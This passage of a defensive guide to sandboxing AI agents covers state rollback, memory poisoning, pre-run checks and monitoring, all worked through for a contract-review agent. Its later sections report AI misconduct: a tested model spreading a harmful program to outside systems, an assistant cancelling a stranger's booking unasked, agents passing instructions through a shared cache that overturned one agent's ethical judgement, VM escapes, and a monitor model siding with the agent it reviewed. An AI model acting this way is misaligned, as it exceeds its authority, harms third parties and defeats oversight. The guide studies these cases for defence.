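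A setting for outbound traffic can also affect who may connect. Older versions of E2B's Python toolkit request public access if a developer sets another network option without specifying inbound access. A developer who only meant to restrict outbound traffic could therefore make a private sandbox public. E2B recommends version 2.60.0 or later. On Modal, developers can't combine a full outbound block with a list of permitted visitor addresses, so those who use such a list have to restrict outbound traffic another way.

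Of these options, Daytona's signed URLs come closest to what the contract company needs, because they cover one port, expire and can be revoked. The company would still have to check the lawyer's login before creating each link, since anyone who received the link could use it until it expired. Modal's list of visitor addresses could limit access to the company's office, but anyone else there could still use a leaked link. The list also doesn't apply to Modal's unencrypted tunnels.

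### Static files, screenshots and private tunnels

A live preview is useful when the result is a running program. If an agent builds a booking form, for example, the reviewer needs to fill it in and see what happens. The contract report doesn't change while the lawyer reads it, so a file would be enough. The collector described earlier could copy the report out, and the company could then close every port and shut down the sandbox for two days.

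The file's format still matters because an HTML file can contain the same scripts and remote images as a live page, and a PDF can contain links. A screenshot is safer because it contains only pixels, but the lawyer couldn't search it or copy a clause from it, and a long report would need many images. It also shows only what someone chose to capture. For the contract report, a PDF with its active content and external links removed is a reasonable compromise.

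TensorLake, another sandbox provider, can connect a port in the sandbox to a localhost port on the reviewer's computer. The reviewer's TensorLake credentials authenticate each connection, so the port doesn't have to be public. This would suit the company's technical staff, but a lawyer would find it inconvenient, and her browser would still run the agent's page.

### Port requirements for the contract agent

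- During the two-day wait, the lawyer reads a static copy of the report, and the sandbox has no open ports.
- If she needs an interactive page, the technical staff open one declared port. Requests from outside can't reach any other port.
- The web server starts in a folder that contains only the report.
- A proxy outside the sandbox checks her login on every request. It removes her login cookie before forwarding the request and adds a strict content security policy to the reply.
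- Each preview link expires after an hour, and the harness creates a new one only after she logs in.
- The preview has its own domain, separate from the application where she approves reports.
- The outbound block also covers the harness, other sandboxes and the rest of the company's network.
- The harness closes the preview before the sandbox pauses. When work resumes, it checks the reviewer's permission again before issuing a new link.

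## Saving, resuming and rolling back state

Once the lawyer has her copy of the report, the contract agent has nothing to do for two days. The company will probably save the agent's state and shut the sandbox down rather than pay for an idle machine with confidential contracts on it. If the company saves too little, the agent loses work, and if it restores the wrong combination of saved state, the agent may rely on a check or an approval that no longer applies.

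### Five kinds of saved state

OpenAI's toolkit has three kinds of saved state. RunState, the harness's record of the run, holds the conversation, the approvals and the agent's place in the workflow. Session state lets the harness reconnect to a particular sandbox. A workspace snapshot holds files that the harness can use to start a new sandbox. Some providers can also save a machine's memory, so that programs continue where they stopped. An agent may also write notes for later runs, such as that the lawyers want notice periods in working days.

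| Saved state | What it restores | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The harness's record | The conversation, approvals and next step | The contents of the sandbox |
| Session state | The connection to an existing sandbox | The conversation |
| Workspace snapshot | Files, in a new sandbox | Running programs, mounted remote storage and the conversation |
| Machine snapshot | Files, memory and running programs | Anything outside the machine, including an outside harness |
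| Notes for later runs | Preferences, corrections and summaries | The work itself |

When a run starts, OpenAI's toolkit checks for a live session supplied by the developer, then a session stored in the harness's record, then any session state supplied separately, and uses the first one it finds. If there is none, it creates a new sandbox, and only a new sandbox can start from a snapshot. This order can prevent a rollback. Suppose that on Wednesday the technical staff try to undo a mistake by supplying Monday's snapshot together with the latest harness record. The toolkit will reconnect to the sandbox named in the record and ignore the snapshot, so the mistake will still be in the files.

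*Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 systems that save agents' state and sorted them into three levels. At the framework level, a system saves only the harness's own data. LangGraph, a toolkit that arranges an agent's work as a graph of steps, does this after every round of steps, and CrewAI, which coordinates several agents, does it by default after every task. At the workspace level, a system saves project files, usually in a hidden Git repository. Hermes, a general-purpose agent, and Cline, a coding agent, work this way. At the machine level, E2B saves a sandbox's files and memory when the developer requests it.

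A system may not save everything, even within the level it covers. By default, Hermes doesn't save files larger than 10 megabytes. Rolling a workspace back from Wednesday to Monday would therefore restore most files but leave a spreadsheet over that limit as it was on Wednesday.

### Why files and memory belong together

Suppose the contract agent keeps a Python session open with its table of renewal clauses loaded in memory. The technical staff find an error and restore Monday's files, but the session still holds Wednesday's table. The next time the session saves the table, it overwrites the restored file with the version the staff had just removed. Restoring only the session would leave it working from Monday's table with Wednesday's files.

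Some coding agents reset the files with Git and lose the state of running programs. To get it back, they have to start again and repeat every earlier command. That took 14.2 seconds on average in tests by Dong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaBox*. Their own system saves files and memory as a pair, and it is fast because it copies only what has changed. In their workload, one step changed about 12 per cent of the process's memory and 0.005 per cent of the files. DeltaBox runs inside a microVM and works as follows:

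1. The agent's process finishes an action and stops at a point where no file is half-written.
2. The process makes a frozen copy of itself. The two share memory until one of them changes something.
3. The file system closes its current layer of changes and opens a new one, using the copy-on-write method described earlier.
4. DeltaBox registers the frozen process and the closed layer as one restore point. If something crashes before this step, the incomplete pair never becomes available.
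5. To go back, DeltaBox discards the running process, switches to the saved layers and starts a new process from the frozen copy.

DeltaBox also writes each process to disk in the background. If it has removed a frozen copy to free memory, it restores from the disk version, which takes 9.29 milliseconds.

| System | Mean time to save | Mean time to restore |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms |
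| CubeSandbox | 839.8 ms | 643.9 ms |
| E2B, on the researchers' own server | 1,072 ms | 424.7 ms |

CubeSandbox and E2B save and restore whole virtual machines. The workload was a tree search on SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults. In the search, an agent tries one repair, returns to an earlier state and tries another. Each search had 30 rounds and averaged about 26 saves and 28 restores. At the speeds in the table, CubeSandbox or E2B would take about 40 seconds per search to save and restore state. DeltaBox's restores would take about 0.05 seconds in total, and it saves while the agent is already waiting for the model. When Dong and colleagues replayed complete searches, state management added 1 to 2 per cent to the running time with DeltaBox and 64 to 104 per cent with CubeSandbox and E2B.

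DeltaBox gives up some isolation for this speed. It runs many alternatives inside one virtual machine, where they share a kernel, while E2B and CubeSandbox usually give each its own machine. It also doesn't save files outside the task's own folder, and it can't undo anything on a remote service. The contract agent saves once and restores once in two days, so it doesn't need millisecond speed. It does need the pairing if any of its programs are still running when the company takes the snapshot; otherwise, a copy of the files is enough.

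### When a correct restoration is unsafe

Wu and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that has to remove malware from a project before release. The agent deletes the malicious code, scans the cleaned project and records that the scan passed. Then something fails, and the user restores the files from a snapshot taken before the cleaning. The harness still has the record of the passed scan, so the agent releases the infected project as verified. The scan result was genuine and the snapshot was intact, but the scan was of a different version of the files.

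The missing property is what Wu and colleagues call execution continuity. The states, decisions, assumptions and effects that matter for security must, after a restoration, still fit together as they could have in one valid, uninterrupted run. In simplified notation, an agent restored at time *r* from a snapshot taken at time *c* resumes from a mixture:

(*S*(*c*), *U*, *W*(*r*))

*S*(*c*) is everything the snapshot covered, as it was when the company took the snapshot. *U* is whatever the agent depends on that the snapshot didn't cover, and it may be newer or older than the snapshot. *W*(*r*) is the outside world as it is now. If the company restores Monday's files on Wednesday, the agent may have Monday's table, Wednesday's conversation and Wednesday's contracts. Wu and colleagues identify five ways such a mixture can go wrong, and the examples here apply them to the contract agent.

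| Failure | Cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete internal state | The snapshot leaves out something the agent relies on | The harness's record shows a checked table, but the corrected table was in a temporary folder that nobody saved |
| Inconsistent snapshot | Its parts come from different moments | The conversation includes a corrected renewal date, but the saved report still has the wrong one |
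| Outside world has changed | A saved judgement depended on facts that are no longer true | The agent plans to send the report to an employee who has since left |
| Different result on repetition | The agent repeats a step that involves chance | A random spot check found an error the first time and misses it the second |
| Unrecorded outside effect | The rollback erases the record of an action but not the action | The agent has sent the report, has no record of it and sends it again |

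Anyone who can trigger rollbacks can exploit the fourth failure by repeating a check until it passes. If a spot check catches a given error 90 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one of ten runs misses it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. The harness should therefore record every failed check where a rollback can't erase it.

### How often restored agents go wrong

Wu and colleagues tested LangGraph, CrewAI, Hermes, Cline and E2B on 347 task traces from two benchmarks, 241 from TerminalBench and 106 from AgentBench. Most of the tasks involved files, databases or the command line. The researchers ran each trace on all five systems, for a total of 1,735 executions. In each execution, they restored a random snapshot with the system's own mechanism and, where necessary, repeated the work that followed. A group of AI agents compared the results with the original run. The researchers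 then checked every case by hand and found that 98.7 per cent of the reported failures were genuine.

The percentages below come from the study's counts, with 347 executions for each system.

| System | Incomplete state | Inconsistent snapshot | Outside world changed | Different on repetition | Unrecorded effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 86% | 0% | 29% | 66% | 5% |
| CrewAI | 95% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 2% |
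| Hermes | 73% | 69% | 13% | 63% | 3% |
| Cline | 82% | 72% | 0% | 79% | 1% |
| E2B | 0% | 0% | 16% | 50% | 0.3% |
| All executions | 67.2% | 28.2% | 11.4% | 67.7% | 2.3% |

Saving more state doesn't always help. Hermes and Cline save files as well as some of the conversation, but their snapshots are inconsistent, a problem LangGraph and CrewAI avoid. Cline lets the user restore the files and the task history separately. Hermes restores the chosen files but undoes only the latest turn of the conversation, however old the files are.

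E2B had neither of the first two failures, because its snapshots capture files and memory at the same moment. The contract company would lose part of that advantage by keeping its harness outside the sandbox, because a snapshot of the microVM doesn't include the conversation or the lawyer's approvals. The company therefore has to save the harness's record and the sandbox at the same pause in the work, label them as a pair and restore them together.

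The researchers counted a difference as relevant to security if it could alter the outcome of the task, so these percentages are not rates of successful attack. The test is broad, because a model may solve the same problem in several ways. But the researchers also built attacks on 30 of the confirmed cases, in which the agent had loaded a malicious set of instructions, and all 30 succeeded.

The comparison between systems also depends on when each one saved its state. E2B lets developers decide when to save, and the researchers chose to save after every tool call. The figure for unrecorded effects is low because few of the tasks changed anything permanent on an outside service. An agent that pays invoices all day would run into this failure much more often.

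### Actions that happen twice

An agent that pays an invoice must also save a record of the payment. If it pays first and crashes before saving the record, it may pay again after being restored. If it saves the record first and crashes before paying, it may never pay. Wu and colleagues built 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources, and forced a failure between the two steps. Acting first went wrong in 90 of the workflows, and recording first went wrong in 93, so changing the order doesn't solve the problem. Because the failures were forced, these figures don't estimate how often a failure occurs between the two steps.

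Payment services have an established defence against duplicate payments. The customer's program attaches a unique reference to each request, and the service ignores a second request with the same reference. This works with ordinary programs because they normally resend the same request. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a restored language model writes its request afresh. Even at the setting meant to make its output most predictable, small rounding differences in the hardware can change the text. If the model invents a new reference, the request looks like a new payment to the service.

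They tested this with Claude Code, an open model called Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank that checked for duplicates. The agent made a second payment in all ten trials with a restoration and in none of the ten trials without a restoration. Ten trials with one model are too few to give a precise rate, but the restoration almost certainly caused the duplicates. They also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found that none guarantees that a tool call takes effect exactly once.

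The simplest fix is to have the harness create the reference instead of the model. The harness can do this when a person approves the payment, save the reference before sending anything, and attach it to every retry. The bank can then recognise the payment even if a restored agent words its request differently. This works only if the service checks references, which ordinary email doesn't.

Zheng and colleagues propose a more general remedy, ACRFence, which sits between the agent and its tools and logs every irreversible call. After a restoration, a small second model compares each new call with the log. It ignores details that change every time, such as reference numbers, and focuses on those that show the call's purpose, such as the amount and the recipient. If the new call means the same as an old one, ACRFence returns the recorded answer without repeating the action. If the call is different,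 ACRFence blocks it until someone explicitly declares a new branch of the work. It also warns the agent about credentials that have already been used.

This would work with existing frameworks and wouldn't need separate rules for every tool. But Zheng and colleagues haven't yet implemented it, and they acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a call or be deliberately deceived. For example, a supplier might send two genuine invoices for the same amount. If ACRFence treated the second as a repeat, the agent would receive the old receipt and leave the invoice unpaid. If it treated a repeat as new, the only remaining protection against paying twice would be the requirement to declare a new branch. The agent shouldn't declare the branch itself, because after a rollback it has no record of the first payment. A fixed reference is more dependable wherever the service accepts one. ACRFence's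 comparison is better suited to the remaining tools, with a person deciding the doubtful cases.

The contract agent's only irreversible action is sending the report. Its harness can record the planned send beforehand and the result afterwards, in a log that rollbacks don't change. If a restored harness finds a planned send with no result, it should check the mail service's sent messages or ask the lawyer before trying again.

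### Two machines from one snapshot

Restoring one snapshot several times can also duplicate random numbers. Programs usually calculate these numbers from a hidden starting value, called a seed. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (Brooker, Graf and colleagues, 2021) explains that two machines restored from the same memory can hold the same internal state and therefore produce the same numbers. The machines may then give different records the same identifier or create the same encryption key. They may also reuse a value that an encryption method must use only once with each key, which can let an outsider read or forge messages.

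A rollback can cause this even on a single machine. If the company returns the agent to Monday morning's snapshot, a program may again generate the numbers it used on Monday afternoon.

Brooker and colleagues describe two ways for a program to notice that it needs a new seed. The operating system can erase the memory that holds the generator's state before it suspends the machine, or it can provide a number that changes each time the machine is restored. Reseeding from the kernel took only 11 microseconds in their tests. But a new seed doesn't help if the program, after being restored, uses a value it generated before the snapshot, because every copy will use the same one. To prevent that, something outside the program has to hold back its connections and other effects until the program has replaced all such values.

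Part of this problem now has a standard solution, in which the Linux kernel reseeds its own random number generator when a virtual machine's generation number changes. The Linux Plumbers Conference's *#snapsafe* (2022) warned that this left the generators inside other programs unchanged, along with any identifiers those programs had already created. Brooker (2022) reported work with the OpenSSL and Java communities to make common generators reseed too. AWS's *#SNAPSAFETY* (2024) described even the kernel's method as still "slightly racy", because it depends on how promptly the system handles the notification of the change.

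Developers still have to do some of the work of making software resume correctly from a snapshot. AWS's *Working with snapshots*, the current guidance for Amazon's hosted microVMs, tells them to create identifiers and secrets only after a machine has started, to use libraries that get their randomness from the kernel, and to install a patched version of OpenSSL. Network connections saved in the snapshot may also need to be re-established. AWS's *Best practices for Lambda MicroVMs* recommends using hooks, pieces of the developer's code that run at set moments, to clean up before a pause and reconnect after it.

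People who test agents sometimes need a restored agent to receive the same random numbers as the original. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) describes a test system that simulated random tool failures but didn't save its position in the sequence of random numbers. Five copies started from each snapshot agreed with one another in all 24 states tested, yet they could all differ from what the original agent would have done. Saving the position removed the differences. A test should therefore restore the random state, although a working agent should replace it. Comparing copies only with each other can miss this error, so checks of a snapshot system have to include a run that continued without being restored.

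### Secrets and instructions that survive

A memory snapshot saves whatever data programs are holding in memory, even if they hold it only briefly. A script may use a password for a second and never write it to disk, but if the company takes the snapshot during that second, the password stays in storage for as long as the snapshot does. So does the text of any contract that a program had open.

Keeping real keys outside the sandbox prevents much of this, because the snapshot then contains only placeholders. If a value has to be inside, OpenAI's toolkit lets developers mark an environment setting as ephemeral, so that it is rebuilt at the next start instead of saved. OpenAI also advises against saving local tokens and generated mount settings. A placeholder can't replace contract text, so the company has to protect a machine snapshot as carefully as the contracts.

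Harmful instructions can also survive. Anthropic warns of "persistent memory poisoning", in which an injected instruction ends up in an agent's notes, its project instructions, a mounted workspace or the saved state of a scheduled task, and the agent loads it again at every start. This nearly happened at Anthropic. After the phishing exercise described earlier, employees discussed the working prompt in the company's Slack until someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. The security staff added a marker to the conversation so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

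OpenAI's memory feature could carry text from a contract into later work. When a session closes, the toolkit extracts summaries and lessons from the conversation and combines them into memory files. At the start of the next run, it adds a summary of those files to the model's input. If a supplier hid text in a contract saying that its contracts never need a renewal warning, the toolkit might record this as a lesson about the task. The false lesson would then affect every later review, possibly including those for other suppliers, even though the contract would no longer be in the workspace.

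A rollback removes such a note only if the snapshot is older than the note and covers the place where the agent keeps it. OpenAI's memory files are in the workspace by default, but developers can keep them on mounted storage, which a rollback doesn't change. The injected text may also remain in the conversation that the harness keeps. Anthropic expects companies to increasingly need classifiers that check saved text when a session starts. These will miss some attacks, as do the classifiers that check an agent's actions.

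Restricting what the agent may write is more reliable. OpenAI's toolkit has a read-only memory mode, in which the agent uses existing notes but doesn't generate new ones. The contract agent could run in this mode with a short file of instructions written by the lawyers. If they want it to learn from their corrections, one of them should read each proposed note before it takes effect. The harness should record the source of each note, so that anyone who later discovers a malicious contract can find and delete all the notes that came from it.

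### Four rules for resuming

The first rule is to renew approvals and tokens. OpenAI's harness record includes approvals, so restoring an old record can bring back a permission that the lawyer has since withdrawn or the agent has already used. Zheng and colleagues tested this with single-use approval tokens. Both attempts to reuse a token after a rollback succeeded when the service checked only that the token was genuine, but the service rejected every attempt when it kept its own list of used tokens. They also cite a user's report of a similar fault in HashiCorp's Vault, a program for storing secrets, in which a single-use token reappeared after a restoration. The list of used approvals must therefore be stored outside anything that rolls back. Each approval should also name the exact version of the document it covers, so that it can't be applied to a later version.

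The agent also has to recheck outside facts. Wu and colleagues found 1,357 phrases in the agents' saved state whose meaning depended on context, including "now" 222 times and "current state" 178 times. If the contract agent notes on Monday that 12 contracts renew "within 30 days", the note may be wrong by Wednesday. A date range such as "between 7 December 2026 and 6 January 2027" stays true, as does a reference to a particular version of a contract. When facts are recorded this way, the harness can check which have changed before the agent relies on them.

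The log of irreversible actions must be outside the sandbox and separate from the part of the harness's record that a rollback replaces. Otherwise, restoring Monday's record would erase the evidence of what the agent did on Tuesday.

Saved state needs an expiry date, and providers' defaults can delete it too soon or keep it too long. When an E2B sandbox reaches its time limit, E2B by default deletes it and its contents. A developer can choose to pause it instead, but E2B then keeps it indefinitely unless the developer sets a retention period. Amazon's hosted microVMs last at most eight hours, and AWS counts suspended time towards that limit, so they can't hold a two-day pause.

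An old machine snapshot also contains old software. By default, a paused E2B sandbox keeps the version of E2B's control program that it started with, even if it stays paused for months. E2B can also save only the files when it pauses a sandbox. E2B says the sandbox then restarts from disk, which can bring in a newer version of the program. This kind of pause ends running processes, so it also discards any passwords or contract text that were only in memory.

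### The contract agent's two-day pause

The contract agent's scripts have finished by Monday evening, so the company can save files without memory. These are the requirements that the pause adds:

- Before pausing, the harness waits until every command has ended. It then saves its own record and the workspace together, under one label.
- The saved workspace contains the report, the table and the agent's working notes, but no tokens, generated mount settings or copies of whole contracts.
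- The company encrypts the snapshot and limits access to the people who may read the contracts. The snapshot expires after seven days, which leaves time for a late review, and the harness then deletes it.
- Only the harness can resume the work. A visit to an old preview link or an automatic retry cannot.
- On Wednesday, the harness starts a new microVM from the saved files, with current software, a new session token and the same limits on files, commands and network access as before.
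- Before the agent continues, the harness checks that the lawyer still works on the case and that the intended recipient may still receive the report.
- The agent receives the lawyer's comments as new input. Any approval to send the report applies to one recipient and one exact version, and the harness records its use in a log that rollbacks don't change.
- If the lawyer wants to return to an earlier version, the harness restores the files and its own record from the same moment. It then compares them with the log, so that the agent doesn't repeat an action it has already taken.
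- The agent cannot add to its long-term notes unless a lawyer has read the addition.

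## Testing a sandbox, and what a sound one cannot prevent

The contract agent's limits now depend on a mount, a firewall, a policy for each command and the settings the harness reapplies on Wednesday. A mistake in any of them can leave a limit unenforced without causing an error. If someone mistypes a folder name, or an update changes a default, the scripts still run and the report still appears. The agent may run more smoothly than before, because nothing blocks its requests.

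Anthropic and Google had a similar problem while testing their models. The cryptographer Green (2026) explains in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that an outside vendor's test environment turned out to have direct internet access. According to the industry coalition CoSAI (2026), one of Anthropic's models published a harmful program that ran on 15 outside systems within an hour. Anthropic found its incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 prompted it to review 141,006 past test runs. The affected organisations hadn't noticed them either. A simple connection test before the first run would probably have revealed the internet access.

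### Checks before a run

CoSAI recommends automatically testing the sandbox's limits before every run. The tests should take place inside the sandbox, using the agent's account and tools, because a test from a staff member's terminal would check that person's permissions instead of the agent's.

Each test that expects the sandbox to block an action also needs a check that the same action works outside it. An attempt to read a file that doesn't exist will fail even in a sandbox with no protection. The staff can therefore put a harmless decoy file in the forbidden folder and confirm that it opens from outside the sandbox. To test network restrictions, they can use a test server that the company owns, after confirming that it responds to another machine.

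| Property | What the check does | What confirms the property |
|---|---|---|
| Scripts cannot read a forbidden file | A script tries to open a decoy among the payroll records | The attempt fails, but the same script can open a contract |
| Scripts cannot change the originals | A script tries to edit a decoy contract in the mount | The decoy's fingerprint stays the same |
| Scripts cannot reach a forbidden destination | A script tries to contact the company's test server | Neither the test server nor the company's DNS server receives anything |
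| Limits bind child processes | A script starts a second program, which repeats the checks above and keeps running | The second program gets the same refusals and ends at the deadline |
| The agent cannot alter the record of refusals | A script tries to change the log, and the staff then read it from outside | Every refusal appears, and the earlier entries are unchanged |

The staff should then repeat the checks with administrator rights inside the microVM. Anthropic expected only two of the six main isolation mechanisms in Claude Cowork's original virtual machine to keep working if the agent gained full control inside it, because those two worked from outside. The contract agent's firewall should pass this second round, but the policy that restricts each command may fail because the microVM's own kernel enforces it.

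These checks take little time, so the harness can run them whenever it starts a sandbox, including after the two-day wait. If a check fails, the agent doesn't start. A pass confirms that the sandbox enforces the policy in the cases tested, but an unknown flaw could still let a script through. The checks also don't cover hosted tools, which their providers can change after a company approves them. Anthropic suggests trying unfamiliar hosted tools on fake data first.

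### A log that reveals changes

If a sandbox blocks an action without reporting it, the contracts are protected, but nobody learns that a script tried to send them. CoSAI therefore recommends alerts for blocked connections, repeated policy violations and any attempt to change the sandbox's configuration. Comparing these events across runs can also reveal a suspicious pattern when each run looks harmless on its own.

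The log has to be outside the agent's reach, but the company must still trust whoever runs the log server. CoSAI distinguishes a log that is hard to alter from one that reveals alterations. One way to build the latter is to chain the entries together. If *eᵢ* is the latest entry and *H* computes a fingerprint, the log stores

*hᵢ* = *H*(*hᵢ*₋₁, *eᵢ*)

Each fingerprint depends on the previous one, so changing an old entry changes every fingerprint after it. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate them all. To detect this, the company can copy the latest fingerprint somewhere independent every hour. An intruder could then rewrite at most the last hour of entries without leaving a mismatch.

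### Two comparisons of sandboxes

Product descriptions can't replace these checks. TNG Technology Consulting's *AI Insight #5* reports a September 2026 test of four sandboxes. The testers built a fake application with a file of secret keys and some user data, and put invented secrets in a folder outside the project. They gave the agent, which ran on models such as Claude Opus and Sonnet, a list of attacks and told it to escape. Permission prompts were off, so the test covered only what each sandbox enforced.

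The six kinds of attack were reading the key file, reading files outside the project, writing or deleting files there, reaching the internet, sending data out, and running dangerous commands. None of the four sandboxes blocked every attack.

| Sandbox | Developer | What held | What did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's built-in sandbox, on macOS | Anthropic | Limits on writing and on gaining privileges | Reading and the network were open, and the agent sent the key file to an outside server |
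| Nono | Open-source project | Isolation enforced by the kernel | On Linux, it couldn't block one file inside a permitted folder, and its network limits needed careful configuration |
| OMAC | TNG | The key file, files outside the project and the network | TNG names no specific failure |
| Docker-based container | TNG | The host's files, the key file and the network | The agent had administrator rights in the container and deleted the container's files |

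TNG developed two of the four, and those two prevented leaks best. TNG doesn't publish its settings or the number of attempts, so others can't easily check the comparison. OMAC also builds its policy from the user's answers to prompts, so a tired user could end up with a looser policy than the testers had.

The result for Claude Code is surprising because Anthropic says its sandbox denies network access by default. The settings or the mode without prompts may explain the difference. A developer who relied on that description would have expected the sandbox to block the upload, and a connection test would have shown that it wouldn't.

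The container's failure is less serious than it sounds, since the host was untouched. The contract agent would lose any report that the harness hadn't yet copied out, but the company would still have its contracts. None of the six kinds of attack targets the host's kernel, so the test provides little evidence about how a shared kernel compares with a microVM.

*Sandboxing AI Coding Agents* (Amiet, 2026), written for Kudelski Security, compares Nono with Docker Sandboxes, Microsandbox and OpenShell. Kudelski sells security services, including assessments of AI systems, but none of these four products, so it has less reason than TNG to favour one of them. It does still benefit when customers worry about their defences.

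The products Amiet chose protect against different things, which makes any single ranking hard to use. Nono relies on the host's kernel. Docker Sandboxes are microVMs with their own kernels, according to Sekaran and Selajev's *Docker Sandboxes vs. Containers*, and Microsandbox also uses microVMs. *Why your AI agent needs two sandboxes* (Geiger, 2026) says NVIDIA's OpenShell catches data leaving the sandbox but can't stop attacks on the kernel. Geiger writes for Red Hat, whose sandboxed containers have the opposite strengths, and he recommends using both.

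The difference he describes is real, though Red Hat has an obvious interest in that advice. Testing only for leaks would favour OpenShell, while testing only for kernel attacks would favour a microVM. The contract company should therefore decide which failures matter most to it before reading any results.

### What isolation hides

Isolation can also block the people and programs that should be monitoring the agent. Companies' security software couldn't monitor activity inside Claude Cowork's virtual machine, which showed up only as one sealed process. That is a serious problem for companies whose compliance rules require such monitoring, and Anthropic advises other developers to plan early for their customers' questions about it.

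Anthropic's usage data suggest that live monitoring matters to users too. Experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. They let it work and step in when it goes off track, which requires seeing what it is doing.

The contract company could install monitoring software inside the microVM, but a script that took over the microVM could switch the software off or feed it false information. The host can record attempted connections, changes to the output folder and memory use from outside, but it can't easily tell which script caused them. Using both gives the staff more detail, and they would have reason to investigate if the two records disagreed.

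The records also need to be reviewed, and Green argues that agents produce far too much data for people to do this, so other models will have to. A company would then be using a cheaper model to guard a capable one and hoping that the cheaper one is trustworthy. He cites analysts at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to review transcripts of the July 2026 attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing.

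This objection is strong for an agent that browses the web and uses hundreds of tools. It is weaker for the contract agent, which has no outbound network access and delivers two files, because monitoring requires less judgement when the permitted traffic is narrower.

### Reach and authority

A sandbox controls what an agent can reach, but it can't ensure that a permitted action is proper. CoSAI illustrates this with a case that ABC Australia reported in August 2026. A personal assistant running on Claude was booking a gym class when it cancelled a stranger's reservation without anyone asking it to. The gym's booking service didn't check whether a user was entitled to cancel a reservation. The assistant had legitimate access to the service and hadn't escaped any sandbox.

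CoSAI concludes that no isolation boundary would have prevented this. A sandbox could have blocked the gym's website, but then the assistant couldn't have booked the class. The problem was the assistant's authority, meaning what it could do with what it reached. The booking service controlled which operations the assistant could call but didn't check whose reservation each call affected.

The remedy is to limit authority as well as reach. CoSAI recommends tying every action to a principal (the person or program acting), an action, a resource and a condition. The contract agent's task needs two such permissions:

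| Principal | Action | Resource | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contract agent | Read | The contracts in this task's folder | Until the review ends |
| The harness, for the lawyer | Send | One exact version of the report, to one supplier | Once, after she approves it |

The service that holds the resource is the best place to enforce such a limit. The gym's server had a record of who made each reservation and could have refused the cancellation. If a service doesn't check, the user's side can put a small tool between the agent and the service. For the gym, that tool would keep a list of the user's own bookings and refuse to cancel any others. It would enforce a limit on the agent's authority at the sandbox's boundary, so the two kinds of control can overlap.

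Authority also has to shrink as agents delegate work, and a subagent may take only actions that its parent may take. Suppose the contract agent asks a subagent to check 12 difficult contracts. The subagent should be able to read only those 12, even though its parent can read the whole folder. If the document store can't express such a narrow permission, CoSAI's rule is to refuse the request rather than grant broader access.

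Some sandbox products are starting to add controls of this kind. Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026) points out that an agent with too many permissions keeps all of them even inside a container or microVM. A newer Nono feature therefore gives each tool call its own limited authority instead of broad permissions for the whole session.

Precise permissions take time to write and are difficult to write for open-ended tasks. If someone asks an assistant to "sort out my week", it may have good reasons to change bookings that nobody thought to list. Even with an exact permission, an agent can still make mistakes, such as putting a wrong renewal date in the report.

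### Agents that influence each other

Green, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, argues from OpenAI's account of the July 2026 incident that agents in separate sandboxes can still affect one another. The agents left instructions for each other in a shared package cache, and these changed what the recipients did. One agent had judged attacking Hugging Face "clearly unethical", but reversed that judgment after another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline.

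Green then asks what would happen if personal agents shared email, chat channels or documents instead of a package cache. Text that takes control of one agent could make that agent pass the text on to others, as a computer worm spreads between machines. This could happen even if every agent stayed inside its sandbox and used only the access it had. Green expects a worm to affect Meta's personal agent, Muse, eventually, even though Muse keeps credentials and safety checks outside its container. OpenAI's researchers have shown that models will pass on self-copying instructions, but when Green wrote in September 2026, nobody had seen such a worm in ordinary use.

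In a simple model, whether instructions spread from agent to agent depends on how many other agents read each affected agent's output (*k*) and the probability that each reader follows the instructions (*p*). Each affected agent then affects *R* = *kp* others on average. With 50 readers and a 1 per cent chance, *R* is 0.5, and an outbreak reaches about two agents on average, including the first. With a 4 per cent chance, *R* is 2, and the number of affected agents can double at each step. Training lowers *p*, and a sandbox lowers *k* if it prevents agents from writing to places that other agents read.

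The incident shows that separate machines aren't enough when the agents share a channel they can write to. Stricter isolation, with a private cache for each sandbox, would have closed that channel. The agents were in OpenAI's research systems, and some were working towards similar goals. A personal assistant with a different task might be less likely to follow an instruction from a stranger's agent, but prompt injection works often enough that developers shouldn't rely on this.

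The contract agent reads suppliers' text and writes a report. If the sales department's agent later reads that report, it could receive an instruction hidden in a contract. Anthropic warns that systems may trust another agent's output more than ordinary tool results because it came from "us". The sales agent's harness should treat the report as outside text, even though the company's own legal department supplied it.

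### Whether sandboxes hold against very capable models

Some researchers doubt that a sandbox can contain a model skilled at hacking. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an August test by the security company Trail of Bits, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber escaped from an ordinary virtual machine often enough to remove the tester's doubts. The tester concluded that such machines expose too much software to attack, and that even running one with a display increases the exposure.

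That result applies to general-purpose virtual machines. A reader's comment under *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* quotes a tester, apparently the same one, on Firecracker, the minimal microVM software. The agent could freeze the machine but couldn't escape, though the tester thought it might have with more time. The difference suggests that removing unnecessary features helps a great deal, though one failed attempt doesn't prove that Firecracker is safe.

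Anthropic reported in May 2026 that the standard isolation components in its products had been dependable, while its own proxy had failed. Its experience comes mainly from running those products, which tests isolation less severely than ordering a capable model to break out. OpenAI later gave its strongest models that order, and some found bugs in microVMs. Anthropic's record is good evidence of where faults are likely to appear first, but weaker evidence of how long the standard components will remain secure.

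A standard component can also fail because of the rules a developer writes for it. CoSAI describes a test in which some of nine leading models found a gap in a hardened sandbox's system-call filter. Linux's documentation had included a warning about this mistake for a decade. Newer models tried more of the standard attacks but didn't find the gap. CoSAI sees this as a possible benefit of safety training, but warns that developers can remove such training from models with public weights.

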